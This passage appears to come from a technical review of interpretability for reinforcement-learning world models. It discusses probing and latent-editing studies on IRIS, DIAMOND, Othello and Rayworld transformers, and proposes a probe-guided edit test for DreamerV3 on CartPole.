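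To test whether a model uses a variable that a probe can read, researchers change the latent so that the probe gives a different value, then check whether the model's predictions change to match. Two studies from 2026 did this, but neither used an RSSM.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, and DIAMOND generates the next image with a diffusion model. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly from both models. They predicted the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, but its vertical position with an $R^2$ of only 0.58 and 0.57.

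Zhang then shifted the activations in a middle layer of IRIS along the direction $\hat{w}$ that the probe had found,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\hat{w}$$

and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 between the size of the shift and the KL divergence for ball and paddle alike. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. The reported interventions cover only IRIS on Breakout, so they give no such evidence for DIAMOND.

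This correlation is weak evidence even for IRIS, because nearly any direction would produce it. The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so for small shifts it grows with $\alpha^2$, whatever the direction. For evenly spread shifts that start at zero, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{15}{16}} \approx 0.97$$

which is exactly the published figure. The measure also ignores what changed. A convincing result would show the predicted ball moving to the position that the probe now gives, with a random shift of the same length as a control.

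*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* describes a stricter test, which compares the prediction from an edited latent with what the simulator would show after the same edit. The paper tests transformers trained on the board game Othello and on Rayworld, where two discs move at constant velocity and each observation is a single line of pixels. The score runs from −1, where the prediction still matches the unedited world, to +1, where it matches the edited one. Two of the three editing methods change the latent until a linear or an MLP probe gives the target value. The third replaces the model's latent at one layer with the output of an inverse map, a network that learns to produce a latent from a simulator state.

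| Environment | Linear probe skill | Edit by linear probe | Edit by MLP probe | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, pieces never flip | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 pixels | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 pixels | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |

The probe scores highest where edits work worst. When pieces never flip, a piece's colour depends only on its square, so the model can predict every legal move without representing colour separately. The probe can compute the colour from the square, so it scores perfectly even on an untrained network.

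In Rayworld, a full-strength linear edit makes the probe's reading of a disc's position match the new position exactly, yet the predicted image hardly changes. The inverse map shows that a latent for the new position exists. So neither a successful probe nor a failed edit along its direction settles whether the model uses the variable. The paper suggests that the transformer shifts recent observations along and refines them into the next one, without ever forming a two-dimensional state of the discs.

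An RSSM may behave differently, because it can't access earlier images and has to carry everything forward in $h_t$ and $z_t$. Another Rayworld experiment gives some evidence for this. Each observation came from a new viewpoint, and the model had to fix its latent before receiving that viewpoint. In the 8-pixel version, the score for edits by the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the part of the model that draws the observation had access to the whole history. Actions in an RSSM play a similar role to the viewpoints, since one latent has to support predictions for every action that might follow.

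Sobotka's circuit edits changed DreamerV3's behaviour, but they started from masks on the weights, not from a probe for a simulator variable. CartPole would be a good place to try the missing experiment, an edit guided by such a probe. The researcher would shift $h_t$ until the probe reads a cart speed 0.5 metres per second higher, then run the model open-loop. After 0.2 seconds of simulated time, the decoded image should show the cart about 10 centimetres (1.6 pixels) further along the track, with the pole swinging as the simulator predicts for the faster cart. If the edit doesn't move the cart further, the researcher should try an inverse map before concluding that DreamerV3 doesn't use the velocity.
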